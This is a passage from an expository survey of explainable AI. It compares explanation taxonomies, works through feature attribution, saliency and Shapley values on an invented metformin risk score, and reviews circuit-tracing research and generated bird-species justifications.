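Sheh and Monteath call any explanation of a particular decision a "justification", whether or not it gives reasons that a person can weigh. By that definition the trace-based metformin sentence is a justification, though it gives a doctor very little reason to accept the flag. The labels are also easy to mix up, and Sheh and Monteath themselves swap depth and scope in a passage on forensic uses.

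Some of the ontology's nine types fit these dimensions well. The trace-based sentence is introspective, shows how the model used its attributes and concerns one decision. The contrastive and counterfactual sentences also show how the model used an attribute, because they locate the model's decision boundary. They can have either source, since an engineer could derive them from the formula and a separate program could find them by changing the inputs. Their scope is less clear, because both concern one flag but Sheh and Monteath give "How far would I need to move this attribute to change your decision?" as an example of teaching. The case-based type also counts as teaching, since Sheh and Monteath include requests for similar cases there. It is usually shallow, but it reaches the deepest level if the earlier case was in the training data and the explanation shows how that case affected the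 weights.

The other five types fit these dimensions badly. The contextual, everyday, scientific, simulation-based and statistical sentences all come from outside the model, which makes them post-hoc rationalisations. That name is odd for the contextual sentence, which gives the real reason the check ran. Their depth is even harder to state. The sentence about lactic acidosis doesn't identify the model's attributes, show how the model used them or describe its training. Sheh and Monteath propose that their dimensions "cover the full space of explanations", but they seem to cover only explanations of a system, not explanations of the world it makes predictions about.

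Sheh and Monteath call the introspective explanation the "one true" explanation at a given level of abstraction, but a decision can have true explanations at more than one level. "The model added 3 for filtration" is true, and so is a list of every instruction that the processor carried out. They agree that a full dump of a program's memory would be introspective but useless. A simpler-looking model does not always help either. If the right answer depends only on whether one number is larger than another, a decision tree needs a great many if-then rules to approximate it, because the tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed value. Sheh and Monteath consider such a tree as uninformative as a neural network's weights, although anyone can trace its path from input to output.

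They require an introspective source for accident investigations and legal compliance. But when a service robot surprises its user, they think an explanation the user will accept may be better than a true one, provided it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. They also warn that end users may be unable to tell the two sources apart, so a user who gets the acceptable explanation might not know to ask for the introspective one.

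### Sorting by purpose

NIST's August 2020 draft of *Four Principles* sorted explanations by what they are for. Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020) and *Can AI Explain Itself?* (2020) summarise its five categories:

- **User benefit:** tells a user about an output, such as the reason for refusing a loan.
- **Societal acceptance:** builds public trust, particularly after an unwanted outcome.
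- **Regulatory and compliance:** helps with audits, such as a safety regulator's evaluation of a self-driving car.
- **System development:** helps staff to debug, improve or maintain the system.
- **Owner benefit:** helps whoever operates the system, as when a film service explains its suggestions by what the customer has already watched.

These categories put almost no limits on what an explanation contains. The same trace-based metformin sentence would fall into a different category depending on whether a doctor, an auditor or an engineer received it.

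 The measure of success for societal acceptance is trust, and a false but reassuring explanation could win that very well.

One of NIST's four principles, explanation accuracy, guards against this by requiring an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. NIST's definition of an explanation includes any evidence or support for an output, so the drug-label sentence from the hospital's separate program would count as one. But it would fail the accuracy principle once the technician had set the kidney weight to 0.

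The final report's abstract still mentions five categories, but its section on kinds of explanation describes them by purpose and style. Style has three elements: the level of detail, the amount of interaction and the format. A siren can be an explanation in this scheme if its pitch or pattern conveys something about a system's status. Phillips and colleagues also discuss the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", in which "Tornado Warning" explains why people should act. The alert omits the reason for the warning, but they consider the brevity appropriate because people need to act quickly.

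Classifying explanations by purpose can separate process descriptions from justifications if the purposes are chosen to reflect that distinction. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, summarise a review of explanation in case-based reasoning that lists five goals for it: to explain how the system reached an answer, explain why the answer is good, explain why a question is relevant, clarify terms and teach the user about the domain. A trace might meet the first goal without meeting the second.

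### Sorting by what someone could change

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, starts from a philosophical account of causes in which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability. On this view, an explanation is useful because it identifies something a person could intervene on. Yao sorts explanations into four types by the intervention they support. Each type is about either the model's mechanisms or its social setting, and is either particular or general.

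- A **diagnostic** explanation identifies what in the model contributed to a particular output. An engineer who learns that filtration added 3 can check or change that weight.
- An **expectation** explanation gives a general regularity in the model's behaviour. A developer can intervene on the form of the model, for example by keeping it a simple sum so that age can never change what filtration contributes.
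- An **explication** explanation makes an output understandable to a particular person. Here the intervention is on the wording or the display, and the test is whether the doctor understands it.
- A **role** explanation is about whether a model should be doing this job at all. The hospital could respond by requiring a pharmacist to review every flag.

Yao separates the types because each has its own test of success. If a patient receives the wrong prescription, confirming that the prescriber was a doctor doesn't reveal whether the doctor made a mistake. But if the complaint is that the prescriber wasn't entitled to prescribe drugs, their qualifications do matter. The types still depend on one another. An explication can be clear but wrong, so Yao wants a diagnostic explanation to establish that the explication matches the model.

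Yao also wants researchers to call much of their work "AI model diagnostics" instead of explanation. Yao compares these diagnostics to an aeroplane's flight recorder, which gives investigators data from just before a crash. The investigators' report may also have to cover the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations.

Yao's examples follow the principle less clearly. Yao classifies saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model, as diagnostic. A contrastive "what-if" tool is classified as explication, because people find contrasts easier to understand. But this tool shows what happens when someone changes an input, which identifies a point of intervention in the model's behaviour, so it ought to be diagnostic as well. Yao also classifies the System Causability Scale as explication, but it measures how understandable an explanation is and isn't an explanation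 itself.

A larger gap is that all four of Yao's types concern the AI system and its use, even though Yao borrows the theory of intervention from work on scientific explanation. The sentence about lactic acidosis supports intervening on the patient by stopping the drug. None of the four types covers that sentence, except as material for making the flag understandable.

### One sentence with five labels

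Current taxonomies classify the sentence "With filtration at 30 or above, the model would not have flagged metformin" in different ways. It counts as counterfactual in the Explanation Ontology and as contrastive for Mattioli and colleagues. For Sheh and Monteath, it would explain how the model used an attribute. Under NIST's draft, it is for user benefit when a doctor reads it and for system development when an engineer does. It is diagnostic by Yao's principle, though Yao's own example suggests that it is an explication.

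These labels are compatible because they describe different properties of the sentence: its content (what it claims and what the claim is about), its method (how someone produced it), its audience and its format. Mixing these properties in a single list is a problem because its types then aren't mutually exclusive.

Chari and colleagues criticise an earlier taxonomy by Arrieta and others for listing text explanations and visual explanations alongside explanations by example, although an example can be a text or a picture. Their own list has a similar fault, because it defines types by different criteria: the trace-based type by content, the simulation-based type by method, the everyday type largely by audience, and the contrastive type by the form of the question. Chari and colleagues acknowledge one of the overlaps in their catalogue of definitions: simulations can have statistical elements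 because people can run them many times, and trace-based elements because people can watch the steps. However, a trace of a simulated patient does not show the steps taken by the model that raised the flag.

Emamirad, Omran and colleagues (2023), in *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, compared 15 surveys and found that most sort explanations by technical method, with only two covering what end users need and know. The meaning of "mechanistic" also varies between papers. Emamirad, Omran and colleagues relate mechanistic explanations to trace-based ones, Das and colleagues use the term for explanations of things like how the heart pumps blood, and Yao uses it for the workings of an AI model. A reader moving between these papers could miss the change of subject and mistake a process description for a scientific explanation.

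The schemes all include accounts of what the system did, variously called trace-based, introspective or diagnostic, and NIST requires explanations to be accurate about the system's process. Sheh and Monteath's scope and Yao's particular-general distinction both resemble the usual division between local and global explanations. The schemes disagree most clearly about explanations of the world. The Explanation Ontology gives these their own types, NIST's definition admits them without a separate category, and the other two schemes have no proper place for them.

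### What a list of questions misses

The psychologist Stephen Draper made the more basic objection that lists of question types don't capture what the asker doesn't know. Three people could ask "Why did the model flag metformin?" and need different answers. A doctor who hasn't seen today's laboratory result needs to know that filtration is below 30. A pharmacist who knows the result and the drug label may want to know whether the model used them. A student who knows all of this may still not see what kidneys have to do with the drug. If a designer answers this question with a trace, it will help the pharmacist but show the student only arithmetic. Clancey's students had a similar problem with the tetracycline rule.

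Joo, Yousif and Keil, in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, describe why-questions as ambiguous between "how" and "for what purpose". Miller takes a similar distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who asks why planets are round can only be asking how they became round, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer had a reason to make them that way.

Chari and colleagues' ontology represents a user's knowledge and situation, and they plan software that would use these, along with the question, to choose a type of explanation. But among the conditions in the table, only the one for everyday explanations depends on what the user knows. The others mostly concern what the system has available, so a system could meet the condition for a trace-based explanation without giving the user any new information.

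According to *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), the philosopher Peter Achinstein treated explaining as an act performed with the intention of producing understanding, and deliberately gave no taxonomy of questions. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) draws on the same theory and concludes that explaining involves answering other pertinent questions as well as the one somebody asked. Unlike Achinstein, it does use question types, which are general questions such as "why" that apply to any aspect of the explanandum. Answering many of these might fill a gap that the user never mentioned, but it would also make the explanation longer, and Mattioli and colleagues warn that completeness makes explanations harder to understand.

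Another approach is to include the learner's knowledge in the taxonomy. *What Does It Mean to Explain?* sorts explanations by what the learner can already do and the type of concept to teach. Its types include demonstrations, analogies and causal chains. A third approach is to let the system find out what the user is missing. NIST's report describes a two-way interaction in which the machine can ask clarifying questions. In 2021 its authors knew of no system that could do this, but chatbots now can. If the student said "I know the rule, but why kidneys?", a chatbot could skip the arithmetic.

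Yao's pluralism offers a reply to Draper that doesn't depend on guessing what the user knows. Yao doesn't claim that the four types are complete or the only way to divide explanations, but each type has its own standard of success. Even if a system could identify exactly what the student was missing, its answer would still have to be true, and somebody would have to know how to check it. Even a perfect record of the model's run couldn't confirm the sentence about lactic acidosis, which has to be checked against pharmacology, whereas the pharmacist's answer has to be checked against the model. Draper's objection is therefore a good reason not to choose an explanation from the wording of a question alone, but types are still needed to decide whether the explanation is right.

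## How can a learned classifier's process be described?

Someone has to examine a classifier to tell a pharmacist whether it used a laboratory result. People can follow a decision tree as easily as a questionnaire, and they can work through a formula with some arithmetic. Nobody can follow a deep network number by number, so researchers summarize the numbers, which always leaves out some information.

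### From a tree path to a full printout

A decision tree is a model that applies one test at a time and uses each result to choose the next test. Suppose the hospital had trained a tree on its past patients instead of a logistic regression. The invented patient might then take this path:

$$\text{filtration below 30?} \xrightarrow{\text{yes}} \text{over 75?} \xrightarrow{\text{yes}} \text{heavy alcohol use?} \xrightarrow{\text{no}} p = 0.88$$

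The path is a complete process description because it contains every test the program ran on this patient, in order. It resembles MYCIN's rule traces, except that a training procedure chose the tests. It is also short, since a tree that covers every combination of three yes-or-no features contains seven tests, but each patient goes through at most three. The 0.88 at the end would be the share of past patients on that path for whom doctors judged metformin unsafe.

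The logistic regression uses every feature for every patient, so it has no path to describe. Its process description is the sum that starts at -2 and ends at 2, which anyone can check. With 400 features, the sum would be just as exact, but a doctor couldn't keep all of it in mind.

A deep network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron works roughly like the whole metformin model. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple curve. The output, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. Only the first layer's inputs are things people already have names for, such as filtration rates.

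Engineers can print the complete trace of a run, with every weight and activation, but the result is a very long list of entries like "neuron 1,407 in layer 12: 0.83". Even for a small language model with a billion parameters, reading the weights at one a second would take about 32 years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the study of neural networks a "strange science" because researchers can measure every part exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any value they like, yet still don't understand the system.

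Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe a trade-off. The most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, which is too complex to grasp, and an explanation becomes easier to grasp as it drops details. They borrow a formulation from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, which amounts to choosing the explanation E that minimises

$$\text{discrepancy}(E, \text{model}) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(E)$$

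where λ reflects how much the reader values brevity. The printout has a discrepancy of zero and an enormous size. Someone debugging the model would set λ low, and a doctor deciding whether to trust one flag would set it high.

### Surrogate models

One way to shorten the trace is to train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the first, and then read the surrogate instead. A tree with the single test "filtration below 30?" is a perfect surrogate for the metformin model's flags, because it agrees with them for all eight kinds of patient. But its process is different, because it does no addition. Anyone who mistook the tree for the model would conclude that age has no effect on the output, when age does affect the model's probability.

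LIME, a widely used method, builds a surrogate for one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. The surrogate is reliable only for cases similar to the one it was built for. For the invented patient, heavy drinking would raise the probability by 0.04, from 0.88 to 0.92. For a patient over 75 with healthy kidneys, it would raise the probability by 0.11, from 0.27 to 0.38. A doctor who applied the first figure to the second patient would underestimate the effect by more than half.

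### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. The inputs are usually the pixels of an image, and the map colours the sensitive ones. The basic version is a gradient, which for the metformin model is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on feature $i$. For the invented patient this gives 0.31 for filtration, 0.10 for age and 0.05 for alcohol. So alcohol gets half as much as age, although this patient doesn't drink heavily and the model added nothing for alcohol. The map measures what a change would do, which differs from what the feature did.

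The opposite error is also possible. If the same features had raised z to 6, p(1-p) would be about 0.0025 and every number on the map would be close to zero, even though those features had produced a very confident flag.

Researchers have proposed many corrections. Mattioli and colleagues compare four gradient-based methods and find that each rests on different assumptions about what an explanation is. Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation, for example, defines an explanation as a set of terms, one per input, that add up to roughly the output. Most of its original experiments were meant to show how good the resulting pictures looked. Another method, Grad-CAM, was justified by how well its maps locate objects. Both are tests of plausibility, so a map that neatly outlines a dog would do well on them even if the network had recognised the dog by the grass around it.

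### Shapley values on the metformin score

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that measure how much each input contributed to an output. The best-known way to compute one uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, a popular version for AI models, the players are features.

The method needs a baseline to compare the patient with. Suppose that 10% of the hospital's patients have filtration below 30, 40% are over 75 and 20% drink heavily, and that these features are independent of one another. The average score is then

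$$-2 + 3(0.1) + 1(0.4) + 0.5(0.2) = -1.2$$

Let v(S) be the average score when the features in the set S have this patient's values and the other features vary as they do among the hospital's patients. With no features fixed, v is -1.2, and with all three fixed it is the patient's own score of 2. The Shapley value of feature $i$, out of $n$ features in the set $N$, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

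To calculate Shapley values, we fix the features one at a time, note how much each one changes the average score, and average those changes over every possible order. Fixing filtration first raises the average score from -1.2 to 1.5. Fixing age then raises it to 2.1, and fixing alcohol lowers it to 2. In the reverse order, it goes from -1.2 to -1.3, then to -0.7, then to 2. Each feature makes the same difference both times because the score is a sum. In a model whose features interact, the order would matter, and the averaging would account for that.

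The contributions are therefore 2.7 for filtration, 0.6 for age and -0.1 for alcohol. Together with the baseline they add up to the score:

$$-1.2 + 2.7 + 0.6 - 0.1 = 2$$

This explanation correctly identifies filtration as the input that mattered most, but it doesn't list the model's steps. The model never subtracted 0.1 for alcohol. The explanation includes that subtraction because this patient gets 0 for alcohol, while the average patient gets 0.1.

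The list can also change with the patient population, even if the model stays the same. In a kidney clinic where 90% of patients have filtration below 30, the contribution of filtration drops to 0.3 while that of age stays at 0.6. Age now looks twice as important as filtration, although the model still adds 3 for filtration and 1 for age, and filtration alone still determines the flag.

Finally, suppose an engineer replaces the formula with a table of the eight possible scores. The new program looks up the score and does no addition. Its Shapley values are the same as before, because v depends only on which inputs give which scores. No method that uses only inputs and outputs could distinguish the two programs, so LIME has the same limit.

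### Circuits and attribution graphs

Researchers have to look inside a learned classifier to describe its steps. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out a network's algorithm from its internal parts. The typical result is a circuit, a part of the network that carries out some behaviour.

A circuit made of single neurons is hard to read because many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network to imitate the blocks of neurons in a language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The second network's units, which they call features, are inactive most of the time. Of the 10 million features trained for a small 18-layer model, an average of 88 were active for each token. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it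 and the words it makes the model more likely to predict.

Substituting the features for the original neurons gives a replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

To study a single prompt they close the remaining gap by hand. They add back whatever error the features made at each layer, and they freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as it was in the original run. The output then matches exactly. With attention frozen, the influence of one feature s on a later feature t is a simple product

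$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The total input to t is the sum of these influences, so each feature works much like the metformin score. Drawing the features as points and the influences as arrows gives an attribution graph.

When a model is given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the word's first letter, and from those features to one that promotes "DAG". The graph therefore shows intermediate steps, which a Shapley list for the same prompt could not show. A graph for an addition problem has separate paths for the sum's last digit and its rough size.

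A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They score the pruned graph for completeness, which is roughly the share of the input to the important features that comes from other features or the prompt rather than from error terms. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 points scored 0.87, the default setting's graph of 55 points scored 0.70, and a graph of 27 points scored 0.58. They then group similar features into boxes by hand, which makes the diagram readable but depends on their judgement.

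A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. In an example graph with a completeness of 0.80, the replacement score was 0.61. The 50% is a share of prompts and the scores are shares of influence in particular graphs, so none of these figures is the percentage of the model that people now understand. They also don't measure whether the labels are right.

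Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the word acts mainly through attention.

A simpler graph can also leave out steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version of the method with separate features for each layer shows a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The standard version collapses this chain into features of the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it omits how Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the original model also works this way, the shorter graph misdescribes its process.

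### How do researchers check a description?

Removing the inputs that an explanation names is a good test for the metformin score, but it can fail when features interact. Suppose a program flags anyone who has filtration below 30 or is on dialysis, and a patient has both. Removing either fact alone leaves the flag in place, so neither seems to have mattered. The reverse test reveals the mistake, because adding either fact to a patient who has neither makes the flag appear.

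*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the same two tests for connections inside a network. In a "noising" test, researchers damage one part of a normal run. In a "denoising" test, they restore one part of a damaged run. They compare the results to sort connections into AND gates, OR gates and adders. A search that uses only noising can miss the members of an OR gate, just as the removal test missed both of the patient's conditions, which would leave the circuit incomplete.

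The stricter check mentioned earlier is to randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes. Suppose the metformin model's random weights are 0.2 for filtration, 1.5 for age and -1 for alcohol. The Shapley values change from 2.7, 0.6 and -0.1 to 0.18, 0.9 and 0.2, so the method passes. A program that highlights abnormal laboratory results would fail, because it would highlight the filtration rate in both cases. A saliency method that only traced the outlines of objects would also fail. The check is easy to pass, though. The kidney clinic's list would pass because it also depends on the weights, even though it ranks age above the kidneys.

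The strongest way to test a claim about a model's internal steps is to intervene on those steps. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. Its graph shows two paths to this answer, one from features for Jordan and one from features for sport. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either group of features in the original model, the output changed a lot but the other group changed much less, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

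In broader tests across pairs of features, they found that the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the model. They then made the same changes in the graph's version of the model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), with a normalised error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, so a single arrow in one of these graphs is better supported than a long chain of arrows.

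Interventions can mislead if the comparison is poorly chosen. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, that would make the selected neurons important to the answer. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference for the right answer depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

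Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three requirements from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that explain what went wrong. Researchers should say that activations represent slow filtration only if the activations correlate with slow filtration, removing that information makes the model worse at its task, and copying the activations into a run on a healthy patient makes the model treat that patient as having slow filtration. The neurons in the capitals test were useful to the model but failed the first requirement.

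Researchers can also compare several explanation methods and trust what they agree on. Schuster and Boge think this is worth doing but not enough, since all the methods may give the same wrong explanation. They want each method to give consistent results across related cases before researchers include it in the comparison. Even then, LIME and SHAP could agree perfectly about both the metformin formula and the table that replaced it without showing which of the two was running.

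### When is a description mechanistic?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- **Model-level:** it explains the network itself, and not a larger system such as a chatbot with search tools.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it goes from cause to effect step by step, without unexplained gaps.
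- **Falsifiable:** an experiment could show that it is wrong.

The metformin arithmetic meets all four conditions. The Shapley list is about the model and can be wrong, but it has no steps, and the average patient used as its baseline isn't part of the model. Current attribution graphs come closer, and the interventions show that they are falsifiable, but they are partial mechanistic explanations at best. Error terms and frozen attention leave gaps in the chain. The features also belong to the replacement model, and experiments are still needed to determine whether anything in the original model corresponds to them.

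Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer. The table of eight scores has perfect behavioural faithfulness to the metformin formula but no explanatory faithfulness.

All this assumes that people could understand the steps if they found them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture without arguing for it. If a network relies on concepts that no human can grasp, even a correct circuit diagram would have parts that nobody could understand.

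### One circuit or many?

On one account, a model has a single idealised explanation for researchers to uncover. Experiments on circuits suggest that the usual tests often can't identify it.

Even the metformin model has this problem. If we keep the starting value of -2 and the weight on filtration and delete the other two weights, the model flags exactly the same patients. Restoring the weight on age, alcohol or both doesn't change the flags, so four "circuits" reproduce every flag. The smallest uses filtration alone, which is a bad description of a run in which the model also added 1 for age. The number of circuits depends on what they have to reproduce, since only the full formula reproduces the scores as well as the flags.

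Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted circuits in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough to test every possible circuit with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to label each circuit's neurons as logical operations.

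They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and their steps could be matched to neurons in 159 ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced this number, but only up to about four tasks.

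These networks are toys, and a language model might have less freedom. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested GPT-2, a real though old and small language model. Their main task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with just three connections, and whichever of the three they excluded, they could still find another good circuit.

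They conclude that a circuit is one valid realisation of a task among many, and that this is a feature of the model's normal operation. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because they ran each circuit with all other connections set to zero, which never happens in normal use. An optimiser searching tens of thousands of connections may find a group that can do the task, but this doesn't show that the intact model used it. Their own results also give some reason to doubt the second claim. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit.

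Yavuz avoided part of this difficulty by leaving the rest of the model running. One of his questions was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the model has to identify Simba first. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character?" changed the answer to Simba. Across three models, the same procedure made the answer start with the intermediate name for 26 of 32 questions, and copying the values of random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

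He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subsets that changed the preferred answer to the *Lion King* question had 4, 7 and 8 neurons in the three models. For 17 of the 28 questions on which the full group worked, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer on its own. This happened mostly when the model's initial confidence in its answer was low, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the data. The pilot was small, but it suggests that such demonstrations show only that a group of neurons can change the answer, not that the model needs that group.

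Completeness also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model, at each size, that best approximates the full model's output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the top of the output distribution, which contains the most likely next tokens. So a test that checks only the model's top answer may make a small circuit look more complete than it is, just as checking only the flags made filtration look like the whole metformin model.

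Whether a circuit needs to be unique depends on its use. Méloux and colleagues note that a person who only needs to predict or control a model can use any circuit that works. They compare this with classical mechanics, where two different formulations make identical predictions. But an investigator who wants to know how a system reached a particular decision can't accept two incompatible answers. For that purpose, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network a circuit leaves out.

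### Should the model have been readable?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be equivalent to that model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, and her objection was strongest for data with meaningful, named features.

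Afroogh and colleagues include a similar argument in their definition of explainable AI. If a surrogate is known to be completely faithful, the original is no longer a black box and needs no explaining. A surrogate for a real black box must therefore be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

The premise is too strong. "The model flags exactly the patients with filtration below 30" is completely faithful about the flags, but it is much shorter than the model and isn't equivalent to it. A surrogate can also be partly faithful to a known degree, if someone has measured its agreement with the model on a sample of cases. Rudin's point about the remaining cases still holds, because a doctor who knows that a surrogate is right for 90% of patients doesn't know whether it is right for a particular patient.

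A different difficulty, raised by Mattioli and colleagues, is that a complete explanation of even an accurate interpretable model would usually be too much for a person to understand. The 400-feature sum is an example, and any summary of it would leave things out. But anyone can check that summary against the formula line by line, which is a big advantage over a summary of a deep network.

Others have argued that thorough testing makes it less important to understand a model. Schuster and Boge reply that it isn't clear how much evidence is enough or how varied it has to be.

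Rudin's argument holds for the metformin checker. A one-line rule raises the same flags, and the formula is readable if the hospital also wants probabilities, so the hospital has no good reason to install a deep network and then explain it. The research on circuits strengthens her case, because the formula is the process that runs and nobody has to choose among rival reconstructions of it. Her argument is weaker for images and free text, where nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does. Unless people decide not to use the model, they must choose between a partial description and none. A partial description that has held up under interventions can support a claim like "suppressing these features changes the answer", but it gives much weaker support to "this is how the model reached the answer".

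## How are readable justifications produced, and what do they show?

Another option is to explain why the network's answer is right without describing how the network reached it. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) contrast two ways to explain why a picture shows a western grebe, a North American water bird. The first is "because filter 2 has a high activation", which they call introspection. A filter is a part of the network that responds to some pattern in the image. The second is "because it has red eyes", which they call justification. They chose to produce justifications, which may be more useful to people who don't know how vision systems work.

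A birdwatcher can check the picture for red eyes, but would find a reference to filter 2 of little use. However, the red eyes are a fact about the bird, and showing that the network used them requires separate evidence.

### Training a network to write about birds

Hendricks and colleagues wanted each sentence to be true of the particular picture and to mention something that sets the species apart. A caption about a large bird with a white neck and a black back fits a picture of a grebe, but it could also fit a Laysan albatross. A field-guide definition sets the species apart but may not match the picture. For example, many downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head, but the one in the picture may not.

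Their system starts with a classifier that recognises 200 bird species with 84% accuracy. A sentence generator, which is another neural network, receives two inputs:

- **Image features:** the 8,192 numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer.
- **The predicted species:** a list of numbers that stands for the species. Hendricks and colleagues computed it by averaging the internal state of another language model over sentences for that species, so it probably carries some information about how people describe such birds.

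The generator writes one word at a time, basing each on the two inputs and the words so far. Hendricks and colleagues trained it on part of a collection of 11,788 bird pictures with five sentences each, and kept the rest for testing. People had written these sentences to describe the birds, not to explain why a bird belonged to its species or how a classifier had recognised it.

Training adjusts the generator to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The relevance loss is small if the generator gives a high probability to each word that a person actually wrote:

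$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_{0:t}, I, C)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $C$ is the species, $w_{0:t}$ are the words so far and $N$ is the number of training examples in a batch. (The paper leaves out the minus sign, which is needed if training is to minimise the loss.) This alone would teach the generator to write ordinary captions, so Hendricks and colleagues added a discriminative loss. The generator writes a whole sentence $\tilde{w}$, and a separate program that sees only the sentence guesses the species. The reward is the probability that this program gives to the correct species. The full quantity to minimise is

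$$L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[p(C \mid \tilde{w})\big]$$

where λ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose "this bird has a long white neck and a red eye" earns a reward of 0.4 and "this is a large bird" earns 0.01. Training then pushes up the probability of the first sentence 40 times as hard. The reward depends on which species the bird really is, and neither loss measures what the classifier relied on.

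Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions, including a "description" model given only the image and a "definition" model given only the species. They scored the sentences with CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a sentence shares with human-written ones and gives more weight to rare phrases. Two experienced birdwatchers also ranked the sentences from five models for 91 images, with 1 as the best rank.

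| Model | Sees | CIDEr, same image | CIDEr, same species | Experts' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Image | 42.0 | 35.3 | 3.11 |
| Definition | Species | 43.8 | 42.6 | 2.92 |
| Full system | Both | 56.7 | 52.3 | 2.78 |

The full system came first on every measure, but the experts' preference was slight, since random ranking would give each model an average of 3. The definition model was only 0.14 behind, although it writes the same sentence for every picture of a species. It never sees the picture, so its sentences can't describe how the classifier processed that picture. Even so, the experts liked them nearly as much. (The paper's text says that the description model came second, but its own table puts the definition model there.)

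The species label can also make a sentence false. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the generator a picture of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a much more colourful species, it wrote about colours that weren't in the picture. In normal use, a wrong prediction from the classifier could have the same effect.

### Learning from written explanations

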